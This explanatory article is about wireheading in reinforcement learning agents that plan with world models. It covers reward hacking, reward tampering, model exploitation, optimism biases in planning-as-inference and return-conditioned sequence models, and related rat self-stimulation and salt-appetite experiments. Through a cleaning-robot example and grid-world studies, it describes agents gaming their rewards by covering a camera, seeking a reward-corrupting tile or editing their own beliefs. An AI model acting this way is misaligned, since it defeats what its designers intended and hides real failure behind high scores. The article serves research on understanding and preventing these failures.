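# Wireheading through an agent's own imagination and world model

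## Agents that plan with a learned model, and four ways their reward can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings, called a world model, and use it to imagine the results of an action before taking it. Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the process that produces it, instead of doing what the designers meant to reward. World models are relevant to wireheading because they give the agent imagined rewards as well as real ones, and because an accurate model can include the machinery that produces the real ones.

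### Reward, return and value

A cleaning robot can illustrate the terms. The *state* is the condition of the robot and its room at a given moment, including where the robot is, where the dust is, and how much charge is left. The robot picks an *action*, such as driving forward or sweeping, and the state changes. The robot never observes the whole state, so it uses the camera images it has received so far to maintain a *belief state*, an internal summary of what the room is probably like now. A small program gives each camera image a cleanliness score from 0 (filthy) to 1 (spotless), and that score is the *reward*.

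The rule by which the robot picks its actions is its *policy*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The sum of rewards along a trajectory is the *return*, and most methods discount the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that scores 0.5 while driving to the dust, 0.5 while sweeping and 1 once the floor is clean has a three-step return of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.76. If it stands still in the half-dirty room, it scores 0.5 three times and its return is 1.355. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a state, which lets the robot judge that state without simulating everything that might follow.

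In Murphy's diagram, the agent computes its reward internally by comparing its own state with its goal. In other treatments, the environment sends the reward along with the observation. The two are much the same in a physical robot, because either way code on a chip wired to a camera computes the reward, and that hardware is in the room the robot acts on.

### The two uses of a world model

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a learned probability distribution

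p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

over the next state s, the next observation o and the reward r, given the present state and an action a. The robot's model takes its belief state and "drive forward", and returns a predicted camera image and a predicted cleanliness score. The part that predicts the score is the *reward model*. If the predicted state goes back in with another action, the model yields a further step, and many such steps make an *imagined trajectory* with an imagined return. Some models leave the images out. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a model that predicts only the quantities its planning needs.

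*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes two ways to get behaviour out of such a model. The first is to search at the moment of decision. The robot in the doorway imagines many short plans, scores each one, carries out the first action of the best plan, then looks again and replans. In board games and video games, the search is usually a branching tree, as in MuZero.

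Alternatively, the designers can use the model to generate imagined trajectories and train the robot's policy on them. After training, the robot acts directly from its policy, without search. The Dreamer family of agents works this way. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, whose designers first train a model to predict video from actions. They then train it to predict the actions and rewards in a fixed dataset, and finally improve the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories that start from situations in that dataset. In this last phase, the learned reward model provides the rewards, and a value function estimates the rewards beyond the imagined horizon.

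A robot that searches with the model is exposed to the model's mistakes at each step, but the new camera image after every action gives it a chance to drop a bad plan. A robot trained in imagination has those mistakes built into its policy, so it keeps acting on them even when it no longer uses the model.

Both uses need an *evaluator* to score imagined outcomes. It may be a reward model, a value function, or an ordinary reward function applied to predicted images. How the reward can go wrong depends largely on which of these is used and whether it grades predicted dust or predicted scores.

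### Where the word comes from

In the early 1950s James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, aimed an electrode at one part of a rat's midbrain and missed. The rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild current (Thompson, 1999, *James Olds*). Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current. In their published experiment (Olds and Milner, 1954, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*), the lever worked for three hours and did nothing for thirty minutes, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. They compared the two periods to sort electrode sites into rewarding, punishing and neutral ones.

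In Olds's own account, which Thompson quotes, the first rat in the lever box stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Another rat, after 24 hours without food, ran down a passage with current at the halfway point and mash at the end. It stopped halfway and never reached the food. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. The rats that starved beside the lever were in other studies, which *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* mentions without attributing them to the 1954 paper.

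The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) is about the death of a "wirehead", a man with an electric current running into his brain's pleasure centre.

The lever did exactly what the rats had learned to expect, so they were not fooled. Olds thought that the current excited cells that normally carry the effects of food and sex, so the rats had found a real way to get reward without the things it usually tracks. An agent can also fail in a different way, by believing that a lever works when it does not.

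### Reward hacking, reward tampering and model exploitation

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the broad term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent optimises an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and does poorly on the true one. Suppose the robot sweeps the dust under the rug. The camera records a clean floor and the scoring program works as written, but the designers picked a measure that hidden dust does not affect. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming, behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". People also use "reward hacking" for any cheating on a task. The evaluation group METR does so in a footnote, quoted by a commenter in *confusion around the term reward hacking*, but notes that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score.

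Reward tampering is a narrower category, in which the agent actually interferes with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its inputs. For example, a robot tampers with an input if it tapes over its camera lens, and with the reward function if it overwrites the scoring program.

Model exploitation concerns the world model instead of the reward. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) counts the model as exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

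J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

So π does better in the real world, but π′ does better in the model. The definition requires only that such a pair exists. An agent exploits its model when its search or training settles on π′.

Suppose the robot's model was trained on few fast spins, and its imagined images of them are smooth, with the dust gone. It predicts scores of 0.5, 1 and 1 for spinning, which give an imagined return of 2.21. It correctly predicts a return of 1.76 for sweeping, so the robot spins. The spin moves no dust, and its real return is 1.355. The *exploitation gap*, imagined return minus real return, is 0.855.

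A gap alone does not establish exploitation. If the model added 0.2 to every score it predicted, each three-step plan would look better by 0.542, but the order of the plans would stay the same and the robot would still behave well. The term "model exploitation" is also ambiguous in the literature. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses it both for this failure and for the ordinary use of a model.

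*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking by keeping the true dynamics and constructing a second reward function that ranks the two policies in the model's mistaken order. The converse is false, as a simple example shows. If the robot is rewarded for every second its brush runs, but the designers wanted the brush off, a policy of always brushing will score higher than one of never brushing. No error about how the room changes could produce that reversal, because neither policy's total reward depends on the room.

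### Four routes to reward without cleaning

| Route | The robot's version | Is the model right? | Does the robot tamper with anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagining success pays | It pictures a spotless room and collects the predicted score | Makes no difference | No |
| 2. The model overrates some actions | It spins, because the model predicts that spinning cleans | No | No |
| 3. Tampering would pay, and the model shows it | It presses its camera against a white wall | Yes | Yes, with the input to its reward |
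| 4. Reward depends on beliefs | It overwrites its own record of where the dust is | Yes about the effect on reward, though the new belief is false | Yes, inside the robot |

**Imagining success.** In ordinary search, the robot uses predicted scores to rank plans, and only the score from the real camera counts as reward, so it gains nothing by imagining a clean room. Imagining would be rewarding in itself only under an unusual design that counts the predicted score as reward at the moment of imagining and also lets the robot choose what to imagine. Dreamer 4 meets something like the first condition, since predicted rewards drive the last phase of its training. But its policy chooses actions and the model predicts their consequences, so the policy cannot simply choose to imagine a successful outcome.

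**Errors in the model.** The spinning robot is the standard case. The fault may lie in the predicted images, the reward model that scores them, or the value function that estimates later rewards. Search makes these faults matter more than their average size suggests, because it looks for high predicted returns, which can come from overestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". The best-known example is Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent, which trained inside a learned imitation of the video game VizDoom.

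A small change to the example would move it to another row of the table. Suppose spinning actually blurred the camera, and the score rose because the dust no longer showed. The model's prediction would then be correct, and the robot would be interfering with its own sensor.

**Planned tampering.** The robot with its camera against the wall receives rewards of 0.5, 1 and 1, for a return of 2.21, exactly as its model predicted. The exploitation gap is zero but the floor is still dirty, so checking only that imagined and real returns agree will not reveal the problem. The "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent choose its own observations, is the pure form of this case.

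*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested wireheading in simple grid worlds, between 7 and 20 squares on a side. The agent approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and plans by tree search. Each grid had squares that dispensed reward and one blue tile that corrupted the reward process for any agent that stepped on it. In different versions, the tile replaced the reward signal, the reward function, the current observations, or the function that produces observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently took the tile, while those with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. This result was largely to be expected, because the experimenters put the tile in the grid and gave the agent a layout that included it, and the tile is the best square for an agent that maximises the reward signal.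 The experiment doesn't show how often a learned model would come to represent such an opportunity unaided.

Whether an agent tampers also depends on how it evaluates plans. In the comments on the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one reader argues that a robot would reject breaking the camera if it applied its current values to the dust its model predicts, because less dust would get cleaned up. Another replies that the learned values might not be about dust. If designers train them on reward, and the model accurately predicts the reward that follows from tampering, the plan to break the camera may still score well.

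**Changed beliefs.** One proposed fix for the covered-camera problem is to compute reward from the robot's belief state, since covering the camera should not make the robot believe the dust is gone. Majha and colleagues point out that the belief is also stored in memory, where a capable enough robot could edit it or replace the routine that updates it. Their grid-world experiments do not test this.

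### Which of these is wireheading?

Writers disagree about what counts as wireheading. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the word only for an agent that tampers directly with the reward signal entering its learning algorithm, and gives separate names to tampering with the reward function and with that function's inputs. By this definition, the robot at the wall is not wireheading. Majha and colleagues count all three kinds of tampering as wireheading, along with tampering with beliefs. The only other kind of misalignment they expect is specification gaming. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement.

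The boundary of wireheading is unclear even to people who agree on the central cases. *Defining AI wireheading* describes an AI that is rewarded for raising air pressure. According to the post, building a small dome around every barometer and pumping in air is clearly wireheading, while filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a failure of alignment but probably not wireheading. The equivalent for the cleaning robot would be spreading a white sheet over the entire floor.

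The spinning robot does not fit any of these definitions well, because it leaves its reward process alone and gets less reward than it would have from sweeping. When training happens wholly in imagination, though, the behavior can arguably be called wireheading. The model is then the process that produces reward, and the policy learns to steer it into states where the reward it produces is wrong. The broad definition, acting on the process that produces reward, can be stretched to cover this.

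These failures need different remedies, which matters more than what they are called. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that reward hacking calls for a better specification of the task, whereas wireheading calls for a design that prevents agents from gaining control of their reward signals. Model exploitation calls for a more accurate model or more cautious use of it. Better predictions would stop the robot from spinning, but they would not keep it away from the white wall and might help it find the wall sooner.

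## Whether an agent can reward itself by imagining success

An agent that learns in imagination usually cannot reward itself by imagining success. Training uses the cleaning robot's high score for an imagined spotless room only to change how the robot acts. The score has no effect on what the model will predict next time. To reward itself, the robot would need a way to raise its predictions without cleaning anything, and the usual way of training a world model doesn't provide one. A few methods do, sometimes without their designers intending it. (Designers can also pay an agent for its thoughts directly, which is a separate case.)

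### What each part learns from

As the robot works, it stores its camera images, actions and scores in a replay buffer. Murphy notes that an agent can use this record to learn its policy, its value function and its world model. An agent that trains in imagination needs the buffer mainly for the model:

| Part | Learns from | Training makes it better at |
|---|---|---|
| World model and reward model | Real experience | Predicting what happened |
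| Value function | Imagined trajectories | Predicting the imagined return |
| Policy | Imagined trajectories | Raising the imagined return |

*Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes a typical agent of this kind, which plays Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of practice. The agent's value function also serves as a baseline, so an action gets credit only if it leads to a higher return than the value function predicted.

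The world model has parameters θ, the policy has parameters φ, and Ĵ(θ, φ) is the imagined return. Policy training changes φ to raise Ĵ. Changing θ could also raise Ĵ, but a standard agent doesn't do this, because it trains θ only to fit real data. Some Dreamer-style agents, such as the one in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), backpropagate part of the policy's training signal through the model, but this signal changes only φ.

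The policy affects the model indirectly, since the robot's actions determine what goes into the buffer. This mostly helps, because when the robot acts on its mistaken prediction about spinning, the camera records the dust still lying there, and the next fit to the data lowers the prediction. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets this correction. The objective doesn't reward either agent for steering its own model towards predictions of high reward, because the imagined return is computed with the current model held fixed.

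Imagining success does not itself give an agent any reward, but training still pushes its policy towards whatever its world model scores highly, even if the score is wrong.

### Value estimates built on other estimates

The value function is less firmly tied to real reward than the rest. If an imagined trajectory has k steps, the training target for the value of its first state is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(ŝₖ)

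where hats mark imagined quantities. The last term, which covers everything after the final step, is the value function's own estimate. If that estimate is too high by 1, then with k = 1 and γ = 0.9 the target is too high by 0.9, and training copies the error to the earlier state.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) studies Dyna-style agents, which update their value function with simulated experience. If the simulation produces a state that could not really occur, the agent's value for that state is a guess. Moving a real state's value towards that guess can mislead the policy, a danger the paper calls the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis. The paper compares four ways of arranging the updates, three of which move the values of real states towards those of simulated ones. The fourth runs the model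 backwards from a real state to states that might have preceded it, and updates the values of those simulated states instead. An error in the simulation then distorts the value of a state that the agent may never visit. The experiments supported the hypothesis and favoured the fourth arrangement.

A perfect model does not remove the problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with an agent on a flat plane, where each action shifts the agent's position. The agent had the true dynamics. Its imagined trajectories started inside a central square and stopped after 10 steps, although a full episode lasted 30. The value estimates exploded and the agent failed to learn. The cause was a set of states that a trajectory could reach only on its last step. Training used the estimated values of these states to set targets for earlier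 states, but never corrected those estimates because no trajectory continued from these states. Correcting the estimates at these states alone eliminated the failure.

Value estimates can grow even when there is no reward anywhere. Suppose the value function extrapolates and always assigns an edge state a value 20% higher than that of the state before it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each round of updates multiplies the earlier state's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so any positive starting value grows about 2,200-fold over 100 rounds.

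A standard agent probably comes closest to rewarding itself when its predicted return rises with no actual reward to support it and its policy follows the prediction. But the agent receives no reward for the inflated estimate, and a policy that follows it will tend to get less reward.

### Letting the model raise its own predictions

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that pays 0.5, or buy a lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The ticket is worth 0.1 on average, so the agent should take the safe action. Let x be the probability that its policy buys the ticket, and q the probability of winning according to its model. The imagined return is

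Ĵ = 0.5(1 − x) + qx

A standard agent fits q to past draws and gets about 0.1. The slope of Ĵ in x is then q − 0.5, or about −0.4, so training lowers x until the policy stops buying tickets.

Suppose training also changes q in whatever direction raises Ĵ. The slope of Ĵ in q is x, which is positive as long as the policy sometimes buys a ticket, so q rises. Once q passes 0.5, buying has a higher imagined return than the safe action, and x starts to rise too. When both reach 1, the imagined return is 1, the real return is 0.1, and the exploitation gap is 0.9. This agent has found a way to get reward from its imagination, at least in the sense that its training objective can go up while nothing in the world improves.

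Keeping some pressure to fit the data softens the effect without removing it. Take a policy that always buys, and choose q to maximise the average log-likelihood of past draws plus λ times the imagined return:

0.1 ln q + 0.9 ln(1 − q) + λq

The answer is 0.1 with λ = 0, 0.5 with λ = 1.6, and about 0.91 with λ = 10. At 0.5, the ticket looks as good as the safe action. Collecting more draws doesn't help if λ stays the same, because the first two terms are averages.

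### Planning as inference

A milder version of this optimism can arise with an accurate model that nobody adjusts. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews an approach that treats planning as a probability problem. The designer adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each time step, meaning "this step was optimal", and makes the probability of "yes" rise exponentially with the reward. The agent then assumes every answer was "yes" and infers which actions it probably took.

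A setting called the temperature, α, controls how sharply reward affects the answer. Suppose that in the lottery α is 0.2 and an outcome with reward r counts as optimal with probability e^((r − 1)/α). A winning ticket is then certain to be optimal, the safe payment is optimal with probability e^(−2.5), about 0.082, and a losing ticket with probability e^(−5), about 0.007. Buying a ticket therefore leads to an optimal outcome with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.007, or about 0.106. This is higher than 0.082, so buying a ticket explains success better than taking the safe payment.

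On the original reward scale, the ticket's score is

0.2 ln(0.1e⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.55

against 0.5 for the safe action. If both actions start out equally likely, the agent buys the ticket about 56% of the time. The preference for the ticket appears at any temperature below about 0.23, and as the temperature falls to zero the ticket's score approaches 1, the value of its best outcome.

Levine gives the general rule for scoring an action when its outcome is uncertain. With α = 1 it is

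Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over what might follow. One excellent outcome can dominate that average even if terrible ones are more likely, so the agent takes risks that a planner using the plain average would refuse. If nothing is left to chance, the formula reduces to the ordinary r + V(s′) and the problem disappears.

Levine traces the optimism to what the agent infers when it assumes success. The assumption is meant to change the agent's conclusions about its own actions, but it also changes its conclusions about how the world responded. If the agent bought a ticket and things went well, the ticket probably won, so the inferred chance of winning is 94%, although it is still 10% in the model. In effect, the agent plans as if it had some control over the draw and incurs a penalty for departing from the true odds. Here the score of 0.55 is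 the imagined average of 0.94 minus a penalty of 0.39, which is too small to cancel the optimism.

The fix is to hold the dynamics fixed. The agent may infer its actions from the assumption of success, but the world has to follow its original probabilities. The score becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

and the ticket falls back to 0.1. At the same temperature the agent now buys it about 12% of the time, because the method still keeps some randomness in its choices.

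This fix requires the agent to have dynamics it can hold fixed. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which criticises the framing that Levine reviews, describes reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system. An agent that doesn't know the true dynamics can freeze only its learned model. This prevents wishful inference about the draw, but the model may still have the odds wrong.

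### Training the model and the policy on one objective

Some researchers drop the separation deliberately. A model can predict well on average and still fail in the few states that matter for the task, or make large errors in places the policy never goes. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect goal for a model whose purpose is to produce good policies. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both parts on a single objective, so the model too moves towards higher reward. What makes this sound is a penalty. In place of the task's reward r, both parts maximise

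r̃ = (1 − γ) ln r + ln(p/q) − (1 − γ) ln(1 − γ)

where p is the real probability of the transition that the model has just generated and q is the model's probability for it. When the model makes a lucky transition likelier than it really is, p/q falls below 1 and its logarithm is negative.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any model and any policy, the expected total of r̃ in imagination is at most the logarithm of the real expected return. A policy with a high expected total in imagination must therefore have a high expected return in reality.

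The lottery shows why the guarantee holds even when the model is far too optimistic. The lottery has only one step, so γ can be 0 and r̃ is just ln r + ln(p/q). The theory requires positive rewards, so let a losing ticket pay 0.001. In the model that maximises the objective, each outcome's probability is its real probability times its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This puts the chance of winning at 99%. The penalty ln(p/q) cancels this error exactly. A win earns ln 1 + ln(0.1/0.99), about −2.29, and a loss earns the same. The safe action earns ln 0.5, about −0.69, so the agent takes it.

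An earlier joint method, VMBPO, leaves out the logarithm of the reward. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, its objective is an upper bound on the return, roughly the mean plus a bonus for variance, the same bias Levine describes. They compared the two methods on a small task where one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind knocked the agent out of the higher-reward state half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and got a lower return than their method, which chose the calmer one.

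In a grid where random noise pushed the agent equally in all directions, the agent learned an optimistic model in which the noise pushed it towards the goal. It learned faster with this model than an ordinary learner did with the correct one, presumably because imagined successes gave it something to learn from early on. In another grid, the model was too coarse to represent the obstacles. The agent found its way round them with the penalty, but tried to go through a wall without it.

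In practice, the agent does not know p, so it estimates p/q with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from generated ones, and the bound holds only if that classifier is optimal. The penalty also discouraged exploration in simulated robot tasks. For those experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and used the classifier only to train the model. In one task, the resulting model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it.

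The simplified method still roughly matched a leading method with a conventionally trained model on three locomotion tasks, and beat it on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, the conventional method's value estimates grew very large, which suggests that it was exploiting its model. These results are evidence that joint training can work without the guarantee, but they don't test the guarantee, because the policy no longer maximised the quantity in the theorem. Designers need to take similar care when they use reward to train a video model.

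### Asking a sequence model for a high return

The same bias appears in agents that do no explicit planning. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action, given the situation and the return the trajectory went on to achieve. An operator then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. This works well if the outcome doesn't depend on luck.

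In the lottery, though, every recorded trajectory with a return of 1 contains a winning ticket. The model therefore buys a ticket every time when conditioned on a return of 1, averaging 0.1, and takes the safe action when conditioned on 0.5. More recordings would not change either choice.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) has a similar example with two gambles and one safe action that always gives a reward of 1. A third of the trajectories that earned 1 came from a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A policy that copies those trajectories earns −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17, on average, though the operator asked for 1.

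They also prove that, with unlimited data, an agent of this kind can reliably achieve a requested goal if and only if learning that a trajectory reached the goal tells you nothing extra about how the environment behaved along the way. The lottery does not meet this condition, because a ticket wins 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time among trajectories that returned 1.

The proposed remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories by what the agent did, ignoring luck as far as possible. A second network is trained to predict the environment's next state from the group label, while the labels are adjusted to make them useless for this prediction. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. All the lottery tickets, including the winners, would be assigned a return of 0.1, so nobody could get a ticket by asking for a return of 0.5.

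On the gambling task, the Decision Transformer's best average score was −0.02, while ESPER reached the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. Training the ordinary return-conditioned agent on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its performance. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks for this kind of learning are nearly deterministic, which hides the flaw. ESPER can fail where its second network cannot learn the dynamics reasonably well.

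### Treating its own action as evidence

Sequence models can also become overconfident without anyone asking for success. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew.

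The model makes no errors as a passive predictor. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there. But when the model chooses a box itself, its choice is a guess, and it applies the same inference to that guess. Whichever box it picks, it predicts the prize with certainty, when the right probability is one half.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices imposed from outside that carry no information about what came before them. The model should use P(prize | do(box 1)), which is 0.5, instead of P(prize | box 1), which is 1. The agent can then learn from what follows its action but not from the fact that it acted.

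Ortega and colleagues also tried a longer example with five slot machines. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any particular rival, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss cuts them by a factor of 3, so the odds still double after a losing pull. In two of three sample runs of twenty rounds, the model mostly repeated a wrong machine. When it treated its actions as interventions, all three runs moved towards the best one.

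A goal can cause the same error, because the agent chose it too. Assuming a high return then gives the agent false information about hidden facts, much as assuming success did in the lottery. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible if the agent's observations already reveal those facts. For example, a robot that can see through the box's lid won't be misled by its own choice.

They propose to prevent the error by having an expert comment on the agent's own attempts, showing what the expert would have done at each point. That requires an expert during training. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that feedback from the environment can replace the expert's comments. Their test is a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never change, while those of the other five vary from game to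 game and are known only to the expert. A model that learned from expert games overestimated its chances of having opened the lock. They then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, and their measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Retraining barely changed how often it opened the lock, which was 17% of the time, against 16% before.

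Douglas and colleagues also describe a case where assuming success makes an agent too cautious. A player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among random players who won, two thirds opened with a heart, because most players who opened with a diamond later picked a heart and lost. A model that imitates the winners also opens with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would have gone on to pick two more diamonds and win if it had opened with a diamond.

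Retraining the agent on its own winning games gradually fixes this, raising the probability of opening with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges to an optimal policy when the reward is all or nothing. That result doesn't cover the lottery at the start, because its safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. If an agent kept retraining only on games with a return of 1, its training data from the lottery would contain only winning tickets.

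## Agents rewarded for their own thoughts or self-assessments

A designer could build the cleaning robot so that it gets reward for its thoughts. Suppose a second chip monitors the robot's internal activity, learns which patterns usually occur just before the floor becomes clean, and rewards the robot whenever one appears. The robot would then get reward for picturing a clean floor, unless the designer added a safeguard.

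*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (Byrnes, 2020) argues that mammals' brains contain something like this chip. Byrnes describes the cortex and some connected structures as a model-based learner, which builds a predictive model from scratch and favours the thoughts and actions that predict the most reward. Older parts of the brain issue that reward, and they can take into account what the animal is imagining. Byrnes has since replaced the post with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), which corrects many details but keeps this idea.

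### The salt experiment

The main evidence comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), in which Robinson and Berridge trained twelve rats in a cage where levers slid out of the walls. One lever always appeared just before a tube squirted sugar water into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, and a third predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

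The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers again, without any squirts. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and began sniffing, grasping and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Days later, when their salt levels were normal again, much of the old aversion returned, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

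The rats had never enjoyed the taste of intense salt before the lever became attractive, so an agent that judges things only by past rewards would have kept avoiding the lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that planning alone does not solve the problem, because a planner that searches through possible futures still needs a value for each outcome, and these rats had only unpleasant memories of intense salt.

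Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that marks recent activity in neurons, in a separate group of rats. In the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, Fos rose by more than 450% in rats that were short of salt and saw the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge report no significant rise there from the shortage alone. The response therefore seems to depend on both the bodily state and the expectation of salt, as Byrnes's theory implies. But Fos levels don't show whether the activity was a reward or a prediction of one.

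### How an inborn rule could score an imagined taste

Byrnes proposes an inborn circuit in rats that issues reward when the body is short of salt and the cortex is imagining the taste. Although evolution could not have given rats a rule about metal levers, it could have given them one about salt, because a shortage can be fatal and learning about it by trial and error would be dangerous.

The circuit needs a way to detect when the rat is imagining salt. The rat learned its own model of the world, so its genes can't specify which neurons will represent "the lever that means salt". Byrnes's favoured answer is a small supervised learner that takes input from a wide assortment of neurons in the cortex. Using signals from the taste buds as the correct answers, it learns which patterns of activity usually precede a salty taste. The same patterns recur when the rat remembers or imagines salt, so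 the learner responds to those thoughts too.

In the 2024 version, the brain has hundreds of these predictors for bodily events, and a much larger one that works as a value function. The hypothalamus and brainstem apply fixed rules to the predictions, taking the body's state into account. The rats' prediction on seeing the lever, "salt is about to arrive", was presumably the same before and after the injections, but the fixed rules responded to it differently.

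An older experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict this. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, but rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer the lever. So the rats apparently had to learn that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, whereas the salt-starved rats did not have to learn that salt is especially good when they lack it.

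Byrnes suggests that timing explains most of the difference. The salt water arrived as the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap. Predictions of bodily events may fade over those few seconds, while predictions of value reach further ahead. Balleine's work supports this. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when they were full, but from the start they seldom went on to open the flap.

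If the timing explanation is right, it also limits how much an animal could gain from pleasant thoughts, because the inborn rules would respond strongly to a vivid expectation of something about to happen but hardly at all to a daydream about next summer.

### Other explanations of the rats

Some readers of the 2020 post thought the rats' behaviour could be explained without rewarding thoughts. One proposed an ordinary planner that knows its own reward function. In a toy world, the function would assign a value to each combination of two facts: whether the agent is short of salt, and whether salt water is coming. The planner would then seek salt even the first time it ran short.

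Byrnes accepts that this would work, and amended the post to say so. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, can check the true reward of any position it imagines. MuZero learns to predict reward from past rewards, so in the rats' position it would have had no relevant rewards to learn from. Byrnes doubts that the cortex works like AlphaZero, because an animal's reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and whole brain regions, which the animal cannot run on hypothetical inputs.

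A related approach gives the agent a simpler function to evaluate. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds a "drive function" to a standard reinforcement learner. The function tracks how far the body is from its healthy balance, so the agent's response to a salty taste depends on its need for salt.

Robinson and Berridge prefer the model that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) set out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In this model the state of the body rescales what a cue is worth at the moment the animal meets it. Slightly simplified, the cue's pull is

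Ṽ = r + ln κ + γV(s′)

where r is the learned value of the cue, V(s′) is the value of what follows, and κ reflects the current state of the body. Suppose r is −3 and V(s′) is 0. In the normal state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pull is −3. If salt shortage raises κ to 150, the pull becomes about +2 without any new learning. But the same κ would raise the pull of the control lever from 0 to 5, and the rats went on ignoring that lever. So κ has to apply only to cues for salt, and the brain still needs some way to identify them. Robinson and Berridge think it uses a sensory memory of saltiness, which brings their account fairly close to Byrnes's.

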